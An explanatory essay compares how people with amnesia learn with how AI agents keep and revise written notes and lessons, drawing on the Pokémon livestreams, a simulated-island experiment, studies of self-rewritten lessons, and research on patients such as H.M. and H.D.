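An agent with fixed weights is better off than the patients in one respect, because it carries no priming from one session to the next. A wrong guess on Monday can't affect Tuesday's session unless the agent writes it down.

Once the agent writes a guess down, it has the same problem as people with amnesia, because a later session can't tell a bare guess, like the one about the gallery plug-in, from a tested result.

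The participants in the word experiments wrote down only the correct answers, so anyone who could have looked at the sheet would have got every word right. Written notes can therefore make up for poor source memory, but only if they leave out guesses or make clear which entries are guesses.

A false note can also keep the agent from finding out that the note is false. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-reinforcing error. In the paper's example, an agent's requests to an online service time out several times, perhaps because of a temporary limit. The agent notes that the service has failed and stops using it, so it never finds out that the service is working again. The museum's agent wrote "Keep it off" beside its guess about the plug-in. As long as it follows that note in later sessions, it won't see how fast the ticket page loads with the plug-in on.

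### False notes in the Pokémon runs

In early 2025 David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, let Claude play the video game *Pokémon Red* on a public livestream. He said in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that he wanted to understand how the model handled work over a very long period. The model kept notes in text files.

According to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 78 hours to get through Mt. Moon, a cave with only a few levels, on its second attempt. On its third attempt, a better system of files helped it find its way. After about a day in the cave, it lost a battle, and the game returned it to a healing centre it had visited before the cave. The model wrongly concluded that it had already got through Mt. Moon and deleted all its notes on the route. Whenever an agent tidies its own files, it risks deleting accurate notes because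 of a mistake like this.

Later in 2025, people who watched Claude Opus 4.5 play Pokémon found that one wrong assumption in its notes could delay it for days, while a good note let it repeat a route without trouble. Within about two months, *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow Up* reported that many of the conclusions people had drawn about the model were already out of date.

Claude had finished the game by mid-May 2026, according to *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon*. Some changes to its tools had made the task harder, such as the removal of a second copy of Claude that reviewed its actions and tried to keep it from getting stuck, and of limits on its memory files meant to prevent mistakes. In June, Qué!'s *Claude Fable 5 es tan potente que se ha pasado Pokémon Rojo* (2026) reported that a newer model had finished the remake *Pokémon FireRed* by itself. Better note-keeping was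 probably only part of the reason, because the models had also become better at seeing the screen and noticing when they were repeating themselves. The early runs show the harm a false note can do, but they are a poor guide to how often current models write one.

### Deleting a false belief

A livestream can't show what the model would have done without a particular note. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) could test this in *Is this machine playing?* because they could copy an agent and edit its files.

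Researchers placed 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for thirty hours, with no task except to be curious and explore. The agents could carry, stack and throw twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour a program cleared the context window and reset the island, but each agent kept its notes. Afterwards the researchers gave four one-hour tasks to these agents and to 13 others with blank notes.

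Experience on the island usually helped. In one task, the agents had to build as many towers of five blocks as they could. Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the 13 newcomers. In another task, the experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers.

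When the task was to build the tallest possible tower, however, experienced agents and newcomers did about equally well. Two experienced agents reached only four blocks, fewer than any newcomer. One of the weakest builders, agent 7, had written in its notes the false belief that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. The researchers deleted every mention of this belief from a copy of the notes, then ran the agent five times with each version. They did the same with true beliefs in two other agents' notes.

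| Agent | Deleted from its notes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The false belief that it should stack blocks by throwing them | Significantly taller towers |
| 2 | How to create more cubes with the rock | Two towers of five blocks on average, down from six |
| 1 | How to throw a block higher by jumping first | 19 minutes to land a block on the highest point, up from 60 seconds, but more objects placed there in the other task |

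The copies differed only in the deleted text, so the experiment is strong evidence that a false note can lower an agent's performance. No study of patients can isolate a single memory like this. Agent 1's result complicates the finding, because its note was true but still seems to have led it to throw objects when carrying them up was slower but more reliable.

Cloos and colleagues chose these three agents because of what their notes contained, and each set of five runs repeats one agent's history, so the results don't measure how common harmful notes are. The researchers also knew which belief was false, which an agent would have to work out for itself when cleaning up its own notes.

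### Marking where a note came from

The simplest remedy is to write down the source of each entry, which source memory would supply in a healthy person. The agent can note whether it observed something, was told it or inferred it, along with the date and the evidence. The museum's agent could have written: "Gallery plug-in may slow the ticket page. Guess from one trial on Monday, while a backup was ending. Test again when no backup is running." In a later session, the agent could tell how far to trust the entry and how to check it.

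The agent has to add this information while it still has it. When the museum's agent wrote its notes on Monday evening, compaction had removed the backup from the record, so the agent could no longer tell that its conclusion was doubtful. The instructions should therefore require a source for every conclusion, in the summary as well as in the notes.

There is little evidence on how much such labels help. The entries in *Belief Memory* include references to the evidence behind them, but Liao and colleagues didn't test the system with only the references removed, so we don't know how much the references contribute. Labels can also be wrong, because an agent that mistakes a guess for an observation will label it as an observation, and an intruder can write any label.

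### Keeping competing explanations

Liao and colleagues tested a more elaborate remedy. Their system stores several possible explanations for the same facts, each with a number between 0 and 1 for how well the evidence supports it. When a new observation supports an explanation, the system updates its number:

new p = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − s)

Here p is the old number and s is the strength of the new evidence, as judged by a language model. Suppose "the plug-in slows the ticket page" starts at 0.7, and the agent makes a supporting observation of strength 0.5. The number rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If an observation instead supports a competing explanation, such as the backup, the number for the plug-in falls to 0.25. The system caps every number at 0.99. When the agent looks up the ticket page, it receives both explanations with their numbers.

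The researchers tried this with Qwen3-Next, an older model, on the simulated household chores in ALFWorld.

| What the memory kept | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Several explanations, with numbers | 60% |
| Several explanations, without numbers | 52% |
| Only the likeliest explanation | 29% |

Simply keeping the alternatives accounted for about three quarters of the improvement over keeping a single explanation. If that holds elsewhere, an agent could get much of the benefit by writing "it was the plug-in or the backup" in ordinary notes.

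But the researchers had built the memory from expert demonstrations before the test began, so these results don't show that an agent can correct its own mistakes. A second test came closer to showing this. The researchers took 102 false entries that the agent's search ranked highly while missing the correct ones, and supplied ten observations for each, some correct and some misleading. The system moved the correct conclusion above the false one nearly twice as often as a memory that kept a single conclusion, and needed 4.75 observations on average. However, the researchers provided those observations. An agent with a note to avoid the plug-in would have to decide to switch it on before it could make any of its own.

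The formula has a weakness too, because it treats every observation as independent evidence. If the ticket page loads slowly five times during the same backup, five observations of strength 0.5 raise the number for the plug-in from 0.7 to the maximum of 0.99. The agent becomes almost certain after seeing what is in effect one event. Liao and colleagues warn that the numbers are not calibrated probabilities.

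### Rechecking old notes

An agent can also test what it has written. One agent on the island had noted that it could juggle two blocks for ten cycles without dropping them, and had built a monument to the achievement. Later in the same hour it tried fifty cycles, and its program reported success after 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come back down. The agent worked out that it had been grabbing most of the blocks again just after letting go. It tried again with proper pauses, managed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds and corrected its notes.

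The agent caught the error because its test produced a measurement that could not be right. With a note that read only "juggling works", it would have had nothing to compare. The agent was allowed only to add to its log, so the original claim remained there, and a later session has to read the correction as well.

Contrary evidence doesn't always lead to a correction. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) followed a run in which a model rewrote its memory after every step. The memory recorded that the agent was in a bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. The next version of the memory had the right room but still listed the substance in the pot. That claim persisted through repeated observations of an empty pot, then became vague and finally disappeared without being corrected. The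 mistake about the room later came back.

Choi and colleagues picked this run after the fact, and the models in their study had three billion weights or fewer, so we can't conclude that current agents often do this. The run does show why rechecking should end with an explicit decision to keep, change or delete the entry. Choi and colleagues also point out that a memory can lose errors just by losing information, including facts the agent still needs. The deleted notes on Mt. Moon are an example.

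### How many false notes build up

Even a careful agent will sometimes write a false note. Suppose it adds e false notes per session on average, and each existing false note has a probability d of being found and removed in any one session. If there are N false notes now, the expected number after the next session is

N(1 − d) + e

The number of false notes, N, stops changing when removals balance additions, which happens when dN = e, or N = e/d. If the agent writes one false note every two sessions (e = 0.5) and each has a 5% chance of removal per session (d = 0.05), the number approaches 0.5/0.05 = 10.

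The number of false notes rises gradually and levels off at about ten. An agent that starts with empty notes has about four false ones after ten sessions, six after twenty and nine after fifty. A manager who finds only two or three mistakes in the first week may therefore underestimate how many will accumulate. Either halving the rate of new errors or doubling the chance of removal lowers the eventual number to five. If nothing removes false notes, their number grows without limit.

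In practice d varies from note to note. The agent discovers a wrong page name as soon as it looks for the page, but it may never discover that an instruction to avoid something is wrong. Suppose it writes an average of 0.4 ordinary false notes per session, each with a 20% chance of removal per session, and 0.1 false instructions to avoid something, each with a 1% chance. The ordinary errors level off at 2 and the false instructions at 10. The false instructions are only a fifth of new errors, but they eventually make up five sixths of the errors in the notes. These figures are invented, but they suggest that rechecking should start with instructions to avoid something. The manager could have the agent list them all and test the ones that rest on a single observation.

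### Whether to forbid guesses

Agents still need to guess when nobody can tell them the answer. Errorless learning depends on a teacher who knows it, as the experimenter did when she said that the word was BLIND. The museum's manager doesn't know why the ticket page is slow, so the agent can hardly find out without guessing.

The agents on the island learned a lot by trying things that might not work. One had recorded as a fact that the rock could not be placed anywhere, but it tried again from higher up, succeeded, and within the hour had used the rock to climb to the island's highest point. Six agents discovered that a block flies much higher when thrown mid-jump, which Cloos and colleagues did not know their simulator allowed.

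One of those six, agent 1, noticed that a block had risen about six units higher than it had predicted. It guessed that the block had taken on some of the agent's upward speed. If so, a block thrown on the way down from a jump should not go as high as one thrown from the ground. It tested this, and the block reached a height of 16.3 instead of 19.6. Other guesses were less successful. One agent decided that the ring flew further than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, though the simulation has no aerodynamics.

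A rule against unverified notes would probably have prevented agent 7's false belief about stacking. But it would also stop an agent from passing on an idea it had no time to test. Letting the agent record guesses, labeled as guesses and with a way to test each one, avoids both problems as long as later sessions heed the labels. None of these experiments compared the two rules.

How freely the agent should test its guesses depends on how much harm a wrong guess could do. Switching the gallery plug-in on for ten minutes at night could slow the page, but hardly anyone would see it. A wrong guess about the payment system could charge visitors twice, so in that case the agent should ask someone who knows the answer or experiment on a copy of the site.

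## How amnesic patients learn skills they do not remember learning

People with amnesia can get better at a task through practice they don't remember, so they don't depend entirely on notes. Researchers have used this ability to teach patients vocabulary, how to operate a computer and even how to do a paid job. But the patients learned slowly and often couldn't use what they had learned when a question changed slightly.

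### Tracing a star in a mirror

In the classic demonstration, H.M. learned to trace a star while looking at it in a mirror. The mirror reverses some movements, so the pencil tends to go the wrong way at the corners until the person has practiced. Researchers studying A.V. gave him the same task ten times a day on three consecutive days and compared his average times with H.M.'s.

| Average time per tracing | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
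|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | 157 seconds | 96 seconds | 67 seconds |
| A.V. | 42 seconds | 25 seconds | 23 seconds |

Neither man remembered the earlier trials. Warming up can explain faster times within a session, but both men were also much faster on the second day than on the first, so they must have kept something overnight. H.M.'s time fell by 57% and A.V.'s by 45%. The larger drop doesn't mean H.M. learned better, because A.V. started almost four times as fast and had little room to improve after the second day. H.M.'s slow start is weak evidence about the effects of amnesia, since he was slow at all movement tasks.

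The finding also holds for mirror reading, a skill that hardly involves the hands. In *Acquisition of Domain-Specific Knowledge in Patients with Organic Memory Disorders*, Glisky and Schacter (1988) cite a 1980 study by Neal Cohen and Larry Squire as evidence that amnesic patients can learn to read mirror-reversed text as fast as other people, even if they don't recollect having practised. Cohen and Squire described the result as a split between "knowing how" and "knowing that".

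They cite similar evidence for jigsaw puzzles, which is surprising because H.M. did the same puzzles day after day without getting any better. But Scoville and Milner reported this in a brief description of his life at home, and a small gain in speed is easy to miss without a stopwatch. Perhaps, too, some patients can learn puzzles and others can't.

In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described hiding a pin in his hand and pricking a woman with amnesia when they shook hands. When he later held out his hand again, she pulled hers back but could not say why. This is an anecdote about one patient, and she learned a reaction to a single painful event, not a skill. Schacter, Chiu and Ochsner (1993), in *Implicit Memory*, count both conditioned reactions and skills as implicit memory.

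Angie was similarly wary of one colleague without knowing why. Such caution can protect a person who has forgotten the reason for it. But neither woman could judge whether her caution was still justified, because she didn't know what had caused it.

### The method of vanishing cues

In the 1980s Elizabeth Glisky, Daniel Schacter and Endel Tulving, psychologists in Toronto, hoped that a personal computer could remind people with memory problems what to do each day. Patients would first have to learn the meanings of computer terms such as "cursor" and "menu". But another team had tried to teach H.M. and other patients the meanings of rare words, with fifteen trials a day for ten days, and the patients had learned almost nothing.

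The Toronto psychologists turned to priming, which amnesia largely spares. After seeing the word CHAIR, people with amnesia complete CHA– with it about as often as anyone else. The method of vanishing cues starts with enough letters for priming to work and then takes them away:

1. A computer shows a definition for ten seconds. It then adds the first letter of the word, with a dash for each missing letter.
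2. If the patient can't give the word within ten seconds, the computer adds the next letter. It continues until she answers correctly or the whole word is on the screen.
3. On the next trial, the computer starts with one letter fewer than she needed the last time.
4. If that is too few, the letters come back one at a time.
5. The patient has learned the word when she can give it from the definition alone.

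Suppose the definition is "programs that the computer carries out" and the patient first says "software" when she sees SOFT. The next trial begins with SOF. If she succeeds, the following trial begins with SO. Unlike in errorless learning, she can guess wrong, but she always ends the trial with the right answer.

Glisky, Schacter and Tulving (1986), in *Learning and retention of computer-related vocabulary in memory-impaired patients*, tested the method on four people. Each learned one list of fifteen terms with vanishing cues and another by ordinary repetition, in which the computer showed the definition for ten seconds and then the answer. They had eight sessions over four weeks, with eight trials per list in each, and one more session six weeks later. The table shows the share of terms they could produce without any letters.

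| Patient | End of eighth session: vanishing cues | End of eighth session: repetition | Six weeks later: vanishing cues | Six weeks later: repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C.H., severe amnesia | 67% | 67% | 73% | 60% |
| H.D., severe amnesia | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| G.R., moderate to severe impairment | 73% | 62% | 80% | 31% |
| B.T., mild amnesia | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

The later figures for C.H., H.D. and G.R. come from the end of that session, after more practice. B.T. did so well at the start of the session that she declined to practise again.

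All four learned most of the terms. C.H. insisted throughout that he had never worked on a microcomputer. H.D. and others sometimes gave a correct answer and were surprised that it was right.

The evidence that vanishing cues work better than repetition is weaker. Patients did clearly better with vanishing cues in the middle sessions, but by the end of the eighth session three of the four did equally well with both methods. Glisky and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage overall, but they pooled the answers across patients and sessions, and many answers from four people are weaker evidence than the same number from many people.

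In *The method of vanishing cues*, Hunkin and Parkin (1995) also taught a small computer vocabulary to people with memory impairments and compared the method with rote learning. People learned with both methods, and neither had an advantage. According to Gopi and colleagues, Hunkin and Parkin thought their task might have required explicit memory, which the vanishing cues method isn't designed to use. Later research suggests that people with milder impairments can benefit from deliberately trying to remember, while those with severe impairments may do better with instructions that encourage an automatic response.

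These explanations are plausible, and B.T., the patient with the mildest impairment, indeed gained nothing from vanishing cues in the original study. But the explanations came after the failed replication. The evidence that people with severe amnesia can learn such a vocabulary is stronger than the evidence that vanishing cues are the best way to teach it. One practical advantage of the method is that patients enjoyed it, while ordinary repetition discouraged them and sometimes made them angry because they failed so often.

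### Slow learning that depends on the cue

Glisky and colleagues also taught the terms to four people without substantial memory problems. They knew all the terms after two to five sessions, whereas C.H. and G.R. still didn't know all of them after eight.

The patients had particular trouble doing without the last remaining letter. They needed an average of 1.9 trials to manage with one letter fewer, until only the first letter remained. Learning to produce the word without that letter took them 8.4 trials, compared with 2.3 for the people without memory problems. Priming can help when the patient sees even one letter. With no letters, the patient has to produce the word from its meaning alone, which is closer to the kind of recall that amnesia impairs.

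A few days after the last session, the psychologists tested the patients with reworded definitions. For example, the patients had learned "loop" as a repeated portion of a program, and now had to complete a sentence about where to put instructions if the computer is to perform the same operations repeatedly. They produced 44% of the words they had learned without letter hints, while the comparison group produced 63% despite having had fewer sessions. Vanishing cues seemed to help here as well, with 51% against 37% for repetition, but this difference could easily be chance.

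The same psychologists then taught patients to operate a computer (*Computer Learning by Memory-Impaired Patients*, 1986). The patients learned to display and erase text, save their work, and write and edit short programs. They needed 26 to 154 trials to master the lessons, while people with normal memory needed 10 to 28. The patient C.H. learned all the basic operations in more than 100 hours of training but did not remember any of the training. Glisky and Schacter found in *Long-term retention of computer learning by patients with memory disorders* (1988) that patients kept such skills for up to nine months.

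But when the psychologists changed the wording of an instruction, patients often couldn't name the right command, and they struggled with open questions about what they had learned. Glisky and Schacter call such knowledge "hyperspecific", meaning tied to the cues present during training. They attributed the vocabulary learning partly to priming, which would help explain the problem because priming is mostly specific to particular items. By contrast, someone who has learned mirror reading can use the skill on words she hasn't practised.

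### H.D. learns a job

H.D. was a clerk at a large company in Toronto when a virus infected her brain in 1980. On memory tests, she could recall nothing of a story or a drawing after half an hour. Her employer gave her a simpler job, but decided in 1986 to eliminate it. Glisky and Schacter (1987), in *Acquisition of Domain-Specific Knowledge in Organic Amnesia*, describe how they trained her for another job at the company.

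Customers who rented copying machines sent in cards with their meter readings. H.D. had to find certain details on each card and type them into a table on a computer. The headings on the card often didn't match those on the screen. For example, the "document number" on the screen was the last six digits of the eight-digit serial number on the card. She also had to type the date in reverse order.

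H.D. first learned the facts about the job by completing 28 sentences with vanishing cues. Her first attempt took 55 minutes and 60 hints, and Glisky and Schacter seriously doubted whether to continue. They continued mainly because other patients had recovered from equally bad starts. After 25 attempts, H.D. needed hardly any hints. She then practised entering cards in sixteen sessions of one to two hours over two months.

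| Stage | Average time per card |
|---|---|
| Start of practice | 63 seconds |
| End of practice | 14 seconds |
| First twenty cards at work | 27 seconds |
| Fourth month at work | about 10 seconds |
| Experienced clerks at the company | 10 to 15 seconds |

A break of two and a half weeks during practice did not reduce H.D.'s speed or accuracy. At work she slowed down at first, partly because the zero was one key further to the right than on the training computer. Other keys were new to her, and she needed prompts to use them. By the fourth month she worked without help, although she did the job only two or three days a month. In the fifth month the experimenter stayed away, and H.D. asked her supervisor two sensible questions.

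Glisky and Schacter had chosen a job that required no problem-solving, and they taught her every step explicitly because they assumed that she could not infer anything. She also had advantages that many patients lack: excellent attention, good typing skills and fifteen years' experience at the company. Her general memory tested as badly after the training as before.

### When a skill carries over to new situations

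H.D.'s next jobs tested how far her learning could extend. In one, she photographed medical records with a microfilming machine. The machine was too big for the laboratory, so she learned about it from labelled pictures and reached a perfect score on 45 sentences about it. She didn't seem to recognise the actual machine when she saw it, but in six days she cut her time per document from 12.3 to 7.3 seconds. It is unclear whether the pictures helped, because there was no one to compare her with.

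The other job was also data entry, from eleven types of document, such as invoices, orders and credit notes. Glisky and Schacter (1989), in *Extending the Limits of Complex Learning in Organic Amnesia*, estimate that H.D. had to learn about 250 separate pieces of information. Many were rules with exceptions. On an order, for instance, the document number was usually the invoice number, but if the order had no invoice number, it was the order number. The training took hundreds of hours over several months.

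Glisky and Schacter then gave her 240 new documents, and she made very few errors on the first attempt. She processed most types about as fast as the 40 documents she had practised repeatedly. At work the documents varied even more, and she slowed down again. She took 49 seconds per document in the first week and 24 in the fifth, while her errors fell from about one in 16 documents to one in 100. An experimenter prompted her to put documents she couldn't handle into a separate tray, and after two or three weeks she did this on her own. The company then employed her full time.

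This is more flexible than the vocabulary study suggests. RR also used her smartphone skills in new situations, in a way Svoboda and Richards call "consistent and creative", and A.V. adapted to each new phone and its software.

One possible reason is that H.D. practised the rules on varied examples. In the vocabulary study, each term had a single definition, so the patients could learn to respond to its exact wording. H.D.'s forty practice documents differed even within a type, so she had to look for the features that mattered.

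A phone helps in a different way, because it stays the same while the situation changes. Entering a dentist's appointment takes nearly the same taps as entering a promise to ring a friend. RR could therefore use her phone in many new situations without changing the skill much. But she still had to notice that the phone could help, and repeating a sequence of taps doesn't explain how she did.

Earlier knowledge must have helped too. A.V. was familiar with computers, and it probably also mattered that all four of his phones ran Android. He also had excellent spatial reasoning, which is useful for navigating an unfamiliar screen. H.D. could type, and she already knew most of the column headings in her second data-entry job from her first.

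Some patients may also have more declarative memory left than their daily lives suggest. When H.D. began training on the eleven document types, she couldn't name any from memory. She eventually named all eleven, and could still do so after five months without training. Glisky and Schacter therefore think that her damaged memory may have contributed to her success, along with the forms of learning that amnesia had spared. They note that her amnesia was less severe than H.M.'s, and they don't know how he would have done. A.V.'s memory tested worse than H.M.'s, so some flexibility seems possible even in very severe amnesia. But nobody has given A.V. the kind of reworded test that the Toronto patients found hard.

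None of these studies can separate the possible reasons. To find out whether varied practice makes the difference, researchers could teach the same patients some terms with one definition and others with several, then test every term with new definitions. Until someone does this, the safest course is to follow Glisky and Schacter's advice and train people under conditions as close as possible to those in which they will use the skill.

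### A skill its owner can't describe

During her training for the first job, H.D. could say that she was learning to type something into a computer, but not much more. Friends and colleagues asked her about it, and her husband noticed that she was embarrassed to have so little to tell them. Well into the training, she could recall two of the nine column headings. At lunch one day, a colleague asked which department she was in, and she couldn't say. She did know that she was getting better at the task, and this pleased her.

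Healthy people can't fully describe many of their skills either, such as how they keep a bicycle upright, but they usually know that they have the skill and remember something about learning it. Amnesic patients can have a skill without knowing that they have it or remembering learning it at all. C.H., for example, could write a computer program but thought he had never touched a computer.

The mirror-tracing results are the clearest evidence that practice can improve performance without leaving a record the learner can consult. H.D. benefited from the cards she had already entered without having to look anything up, unlike someone who relies on a notebook.

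Despite this advantage, the patients' knowledge was hard to inspect. H.D.'s supervisor could have corrected a wrong line in a notebook by crossing it out. But if H.D. had practised a wrong step a thousand times, she might not have been able to say that it was part of her routine. Her supervisor would have had to watch her enter a stack of cards to find out what she had learned.

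## Written lessons in place of skill learning

H.D. learned to enter cards as fast as an experienced clerk but could hardly describe what she was learning. An agent with fixed weights, by contrast, can describe every step of its practice if it keeps a log, but it improves only through what it reads, not through the practice itself.

Suppose the museum's agent has put forty event pages on the website and found that the calendar rejects dates with the month written as a word, that very large pictures disappear without warning, and that concerts need a link to the ticket shop. A person would do the forty-first page faster without thinking about why. The agent will repeat its early mistakes unless it receives something from its work on those forty pages, and there are three ways to provide that.

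| Substitute for practice | What it stores | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | What the agent did in each past job, and how it turned out | They fill the context window, and the agent may copy an old solution without checking it |
| Written lessons | General rules drawn from many jobs | The rules may be wrong, too broad or too narrow |
| Weight updates | Small changes to the model's weights | They can damage other abilities, and nobody can read what the model has learned |

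Developers often put written lessons for one kind of task into a skill file, a set of instructions that may come with templates or small programs. An agent can also write such a file itself through note consolidation, and many recent memory systems have the agent revise its lessons after every job.

### Lessons that got worse with rewriting

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this practice under conditions that should have made it easy. They used puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. They picked 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes, and showed it the correct solutions while it wrote its lessons. The model either wrote lessons from all 19 puzzles together (the one-pass condition) or updated its lessons after each puzzle (the streaming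 condition). It then tried the same puzzles again.

With the one-pass lessons, GPT-5.4 still solved at least 18 of them. With the streamed lessons it solved only 10 after ten rounds, a fall from 100% to 53%. (In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that the model failed on 54% of the puzzles, but their results show that it failed on 9 of 19, or 47%.)

Some of this fall may be due to chance, because a model that solves a puzzle once can fail the next time. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, the model averaged 70% with one-pass lessons and 56% with streamed ones. The gap of 14 percentage points is a better estimate of the harm from streaming than the original 47.

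They also ran a larger set of 33 puzzles ten times.

| Lessons | Average share solved | Solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The first row somewhat overstates the model's performance, because Zhang and colleagues chose puzzles that the model had solved in at least half of its runs without notes. This selection doesn't affect the fall from 55.1% to 38.5% between the first and tenth rounds. After one round, the average had hardly changed, but the model never solved eleven of the puzzles and solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons seem to have made the model more consistent, both in solving some puzzles and in failing others.

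The most useful comparison is with an agent that keeps its raw records. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a stream of 400 solved puzzles, then tested it on 50 new ones of the same types. They varied what it could do with its lessons after each solved puzzle.

| What the agent kept | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6% |
| Lessons that it could rewrite | 43.2% |
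| Lessons that it could only add to | 50.0% |
| Lessons that it could add or delete, but not rewrite | 64.0% |
| Lessons that it added without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Raw records of the solutions | 76.6% |

Rewriting caused much of the harm, while deleting whole entries helped. Seeing the earlier lessons also did harm, presumably because the model built on its own mistakes. But hiding them is hardly practical, because an agent that can't see its earlier lessons can't avoid repeating them. When the agent worked through eight puzzles at a time without seeing them, it wrote almost five times as many entries, overran its context window and lost its advantage. Even the best lessons did worse than the raw records, so the model must have lost some information the first time it summarised a solution.

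Agents do better with raw records than with written lessons in some tests but not others. In simulated household chores, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 91% of the time with all its raw records and at most 75% with any of three systems for writing lessons. In tasks involving everyday apps, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better with one kind of written lesson than with any selection of records.

Stronger models that manage their own notes have the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues let four such models inspect, revise and delete entries freely.

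| Model | Without notes | At its best point | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The decline is probably smaller than it looks, because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its notes than without them, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up worse than if they had never taken notes.

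### Wrong groups, lost conditions and narrow examples

Zhang and colleagues traced the faulty lessons to three mechanisms.

The first is grouping jobs wrongly. The agent has to decide which jobs belong together before it can draw a general lesson. One stream contained six types of puzzle. When the model was free to keep raw records, it kept examples of all six, but only after 568 puzzles. When it had to write lessons after every eight puzzles, it often merged types that had nothing in common. The museum's agent might treat concerts and school visits as one kind of event and write a single rule about tickets for both.

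Lessons can also lose their conditions. After a few rewrites, "Add a link to the ticket shop if the event is a concert" may become "Add a link to the ticket shop". In the household simulation, some tasks required the agent to clean an object before putting it away and others didn't. The more lessons the model drew from one kind of task, the more those lessons interfered with the other kind.

The third mechanism is overfitting, or learning the details of particular examples instead of what they have in common. After a long run of puzzles of one type, the model still did well on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. In a science simulation, one model's lessons included the advice to "use a lighter directly on a marshmallow when boiling is not possible".

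Part of the harm is easy to undo. With one set of damaged lessons, an automatic search for better instructions raised accuracy from 48% to 66%. The winning instructions told the model to treat each lesson "only as a tentative hint, not a correct rule". In effect, this labels the lessons as guesses, but it can't restore a condition that the model has deleted, so the agent needs the original records for that.

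### Lessons for one job only

If the agent keeps its records, it can write a new lesson whenever it needs one. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) compared this approach with three others across nine combinations of three models and three simulated environments. In each combination, an agent practised for ten rounds and then tried new tasks with its memory frozen.

| Memory | Average success on new tasks |
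|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Raw records | 53.5% |
| Stored lessons | 49.0% |
| Raw records and stored lessons | 49.3% |
| Raw records, with a lesson written for each task and then deleted | 59.9% |

Stored lessons were better than no memory, but adding them to the raw records made the agents worse on average. The approach in the last row had an extra advantage because the agent could also choose what kind of lesson to write, or write none, based on what had worked before. A narrower test controlled for this by changing only whether the agent deleted its lessons or stored them for later. Deleting them was better in all four combinations tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points.

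Wang and colleagues think a stored error can return after someone deletes it, which they call error reproduction. Suppose the museum's agent wrongly concludes that the calendar rejects photos, so it leaves them out of the next ten pages, and all ten work. The manager deletes the rule. When the agent next reviews its records, it sees that pages without photos always succeed, and it writes the rule again. In most of the six settings studied, lessons derived from a poor lesson were more often poor, but difficult tasks could explain both the original poor lessons and the later ones, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have shown a cause.

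They also tested the immediate effect of a lesson's content. On 30 tasks, a model succeeded 23% of the time without lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. The benefit of correct lessons is fairly clear, but incorrect ones led to only about one more failed task.

Checking lessons before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened every new lesson, an agent that relied on stored lessons improved from 39% to 46% on a simulated shopping task. But when Wang and colleagues gave the screened lessons to the agent that normally deleted its own lessons, its success rate fell from 56% to 44%. A lesson that passes screening can still hurt performance on a task it doesn't suit.

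### A lesson from bad luck

A job can also go wrong by chance, and then there is nothing to learn from it. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether models draw a lesson anyway, using 256 invented situations with two tools for the same job. In each, a log of at least 180 runs per tool showed a success rate of 80% to 93% for one tool and 50% to 70% for the other. A model read about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the news of the failure and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

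Nakayashiki tested eleven models and published the plan and analysis method before the main run. With the lesson, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, although they had the same log and the same information about the failure. The lesson made much less difference after the worse tool had succeeded by chance, when models chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% without.

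Not all of the 11.6% were clear mistakes. In half of the situations, the log included a statement that failures were independent of one another, and the lesson raised the share of bad choices by about 4 percentage points. In the other half, it raised the share by 18 points, but without that statement a model could reasonably have suspected that the better tool had developed a fault.

Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time after reading its own lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Instructions helped the weaker models. The overall rate of bad choices fell to 7.5% when Nakayashiki asked the writer to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, and to 3.1% when the writer got the same instructions after successes and failures and could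 reply that nothing needed to change.

Unlike Claparède's patient, the models had the evidence in front of them, and some still gave the lesson more weight than several hundred runs.

### Skill files by people and by agents

People can write the lessons instead. For *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance and office work, along with skill files written by people who knew the field. Across 18 combinations of a model and the program that runs it, the files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. This is the strongest evidence that written lessons work, but the average gain is probably smaller on tasks in general, because Li and colleagues dropped proposed tasks on which the files made no measurable difference.

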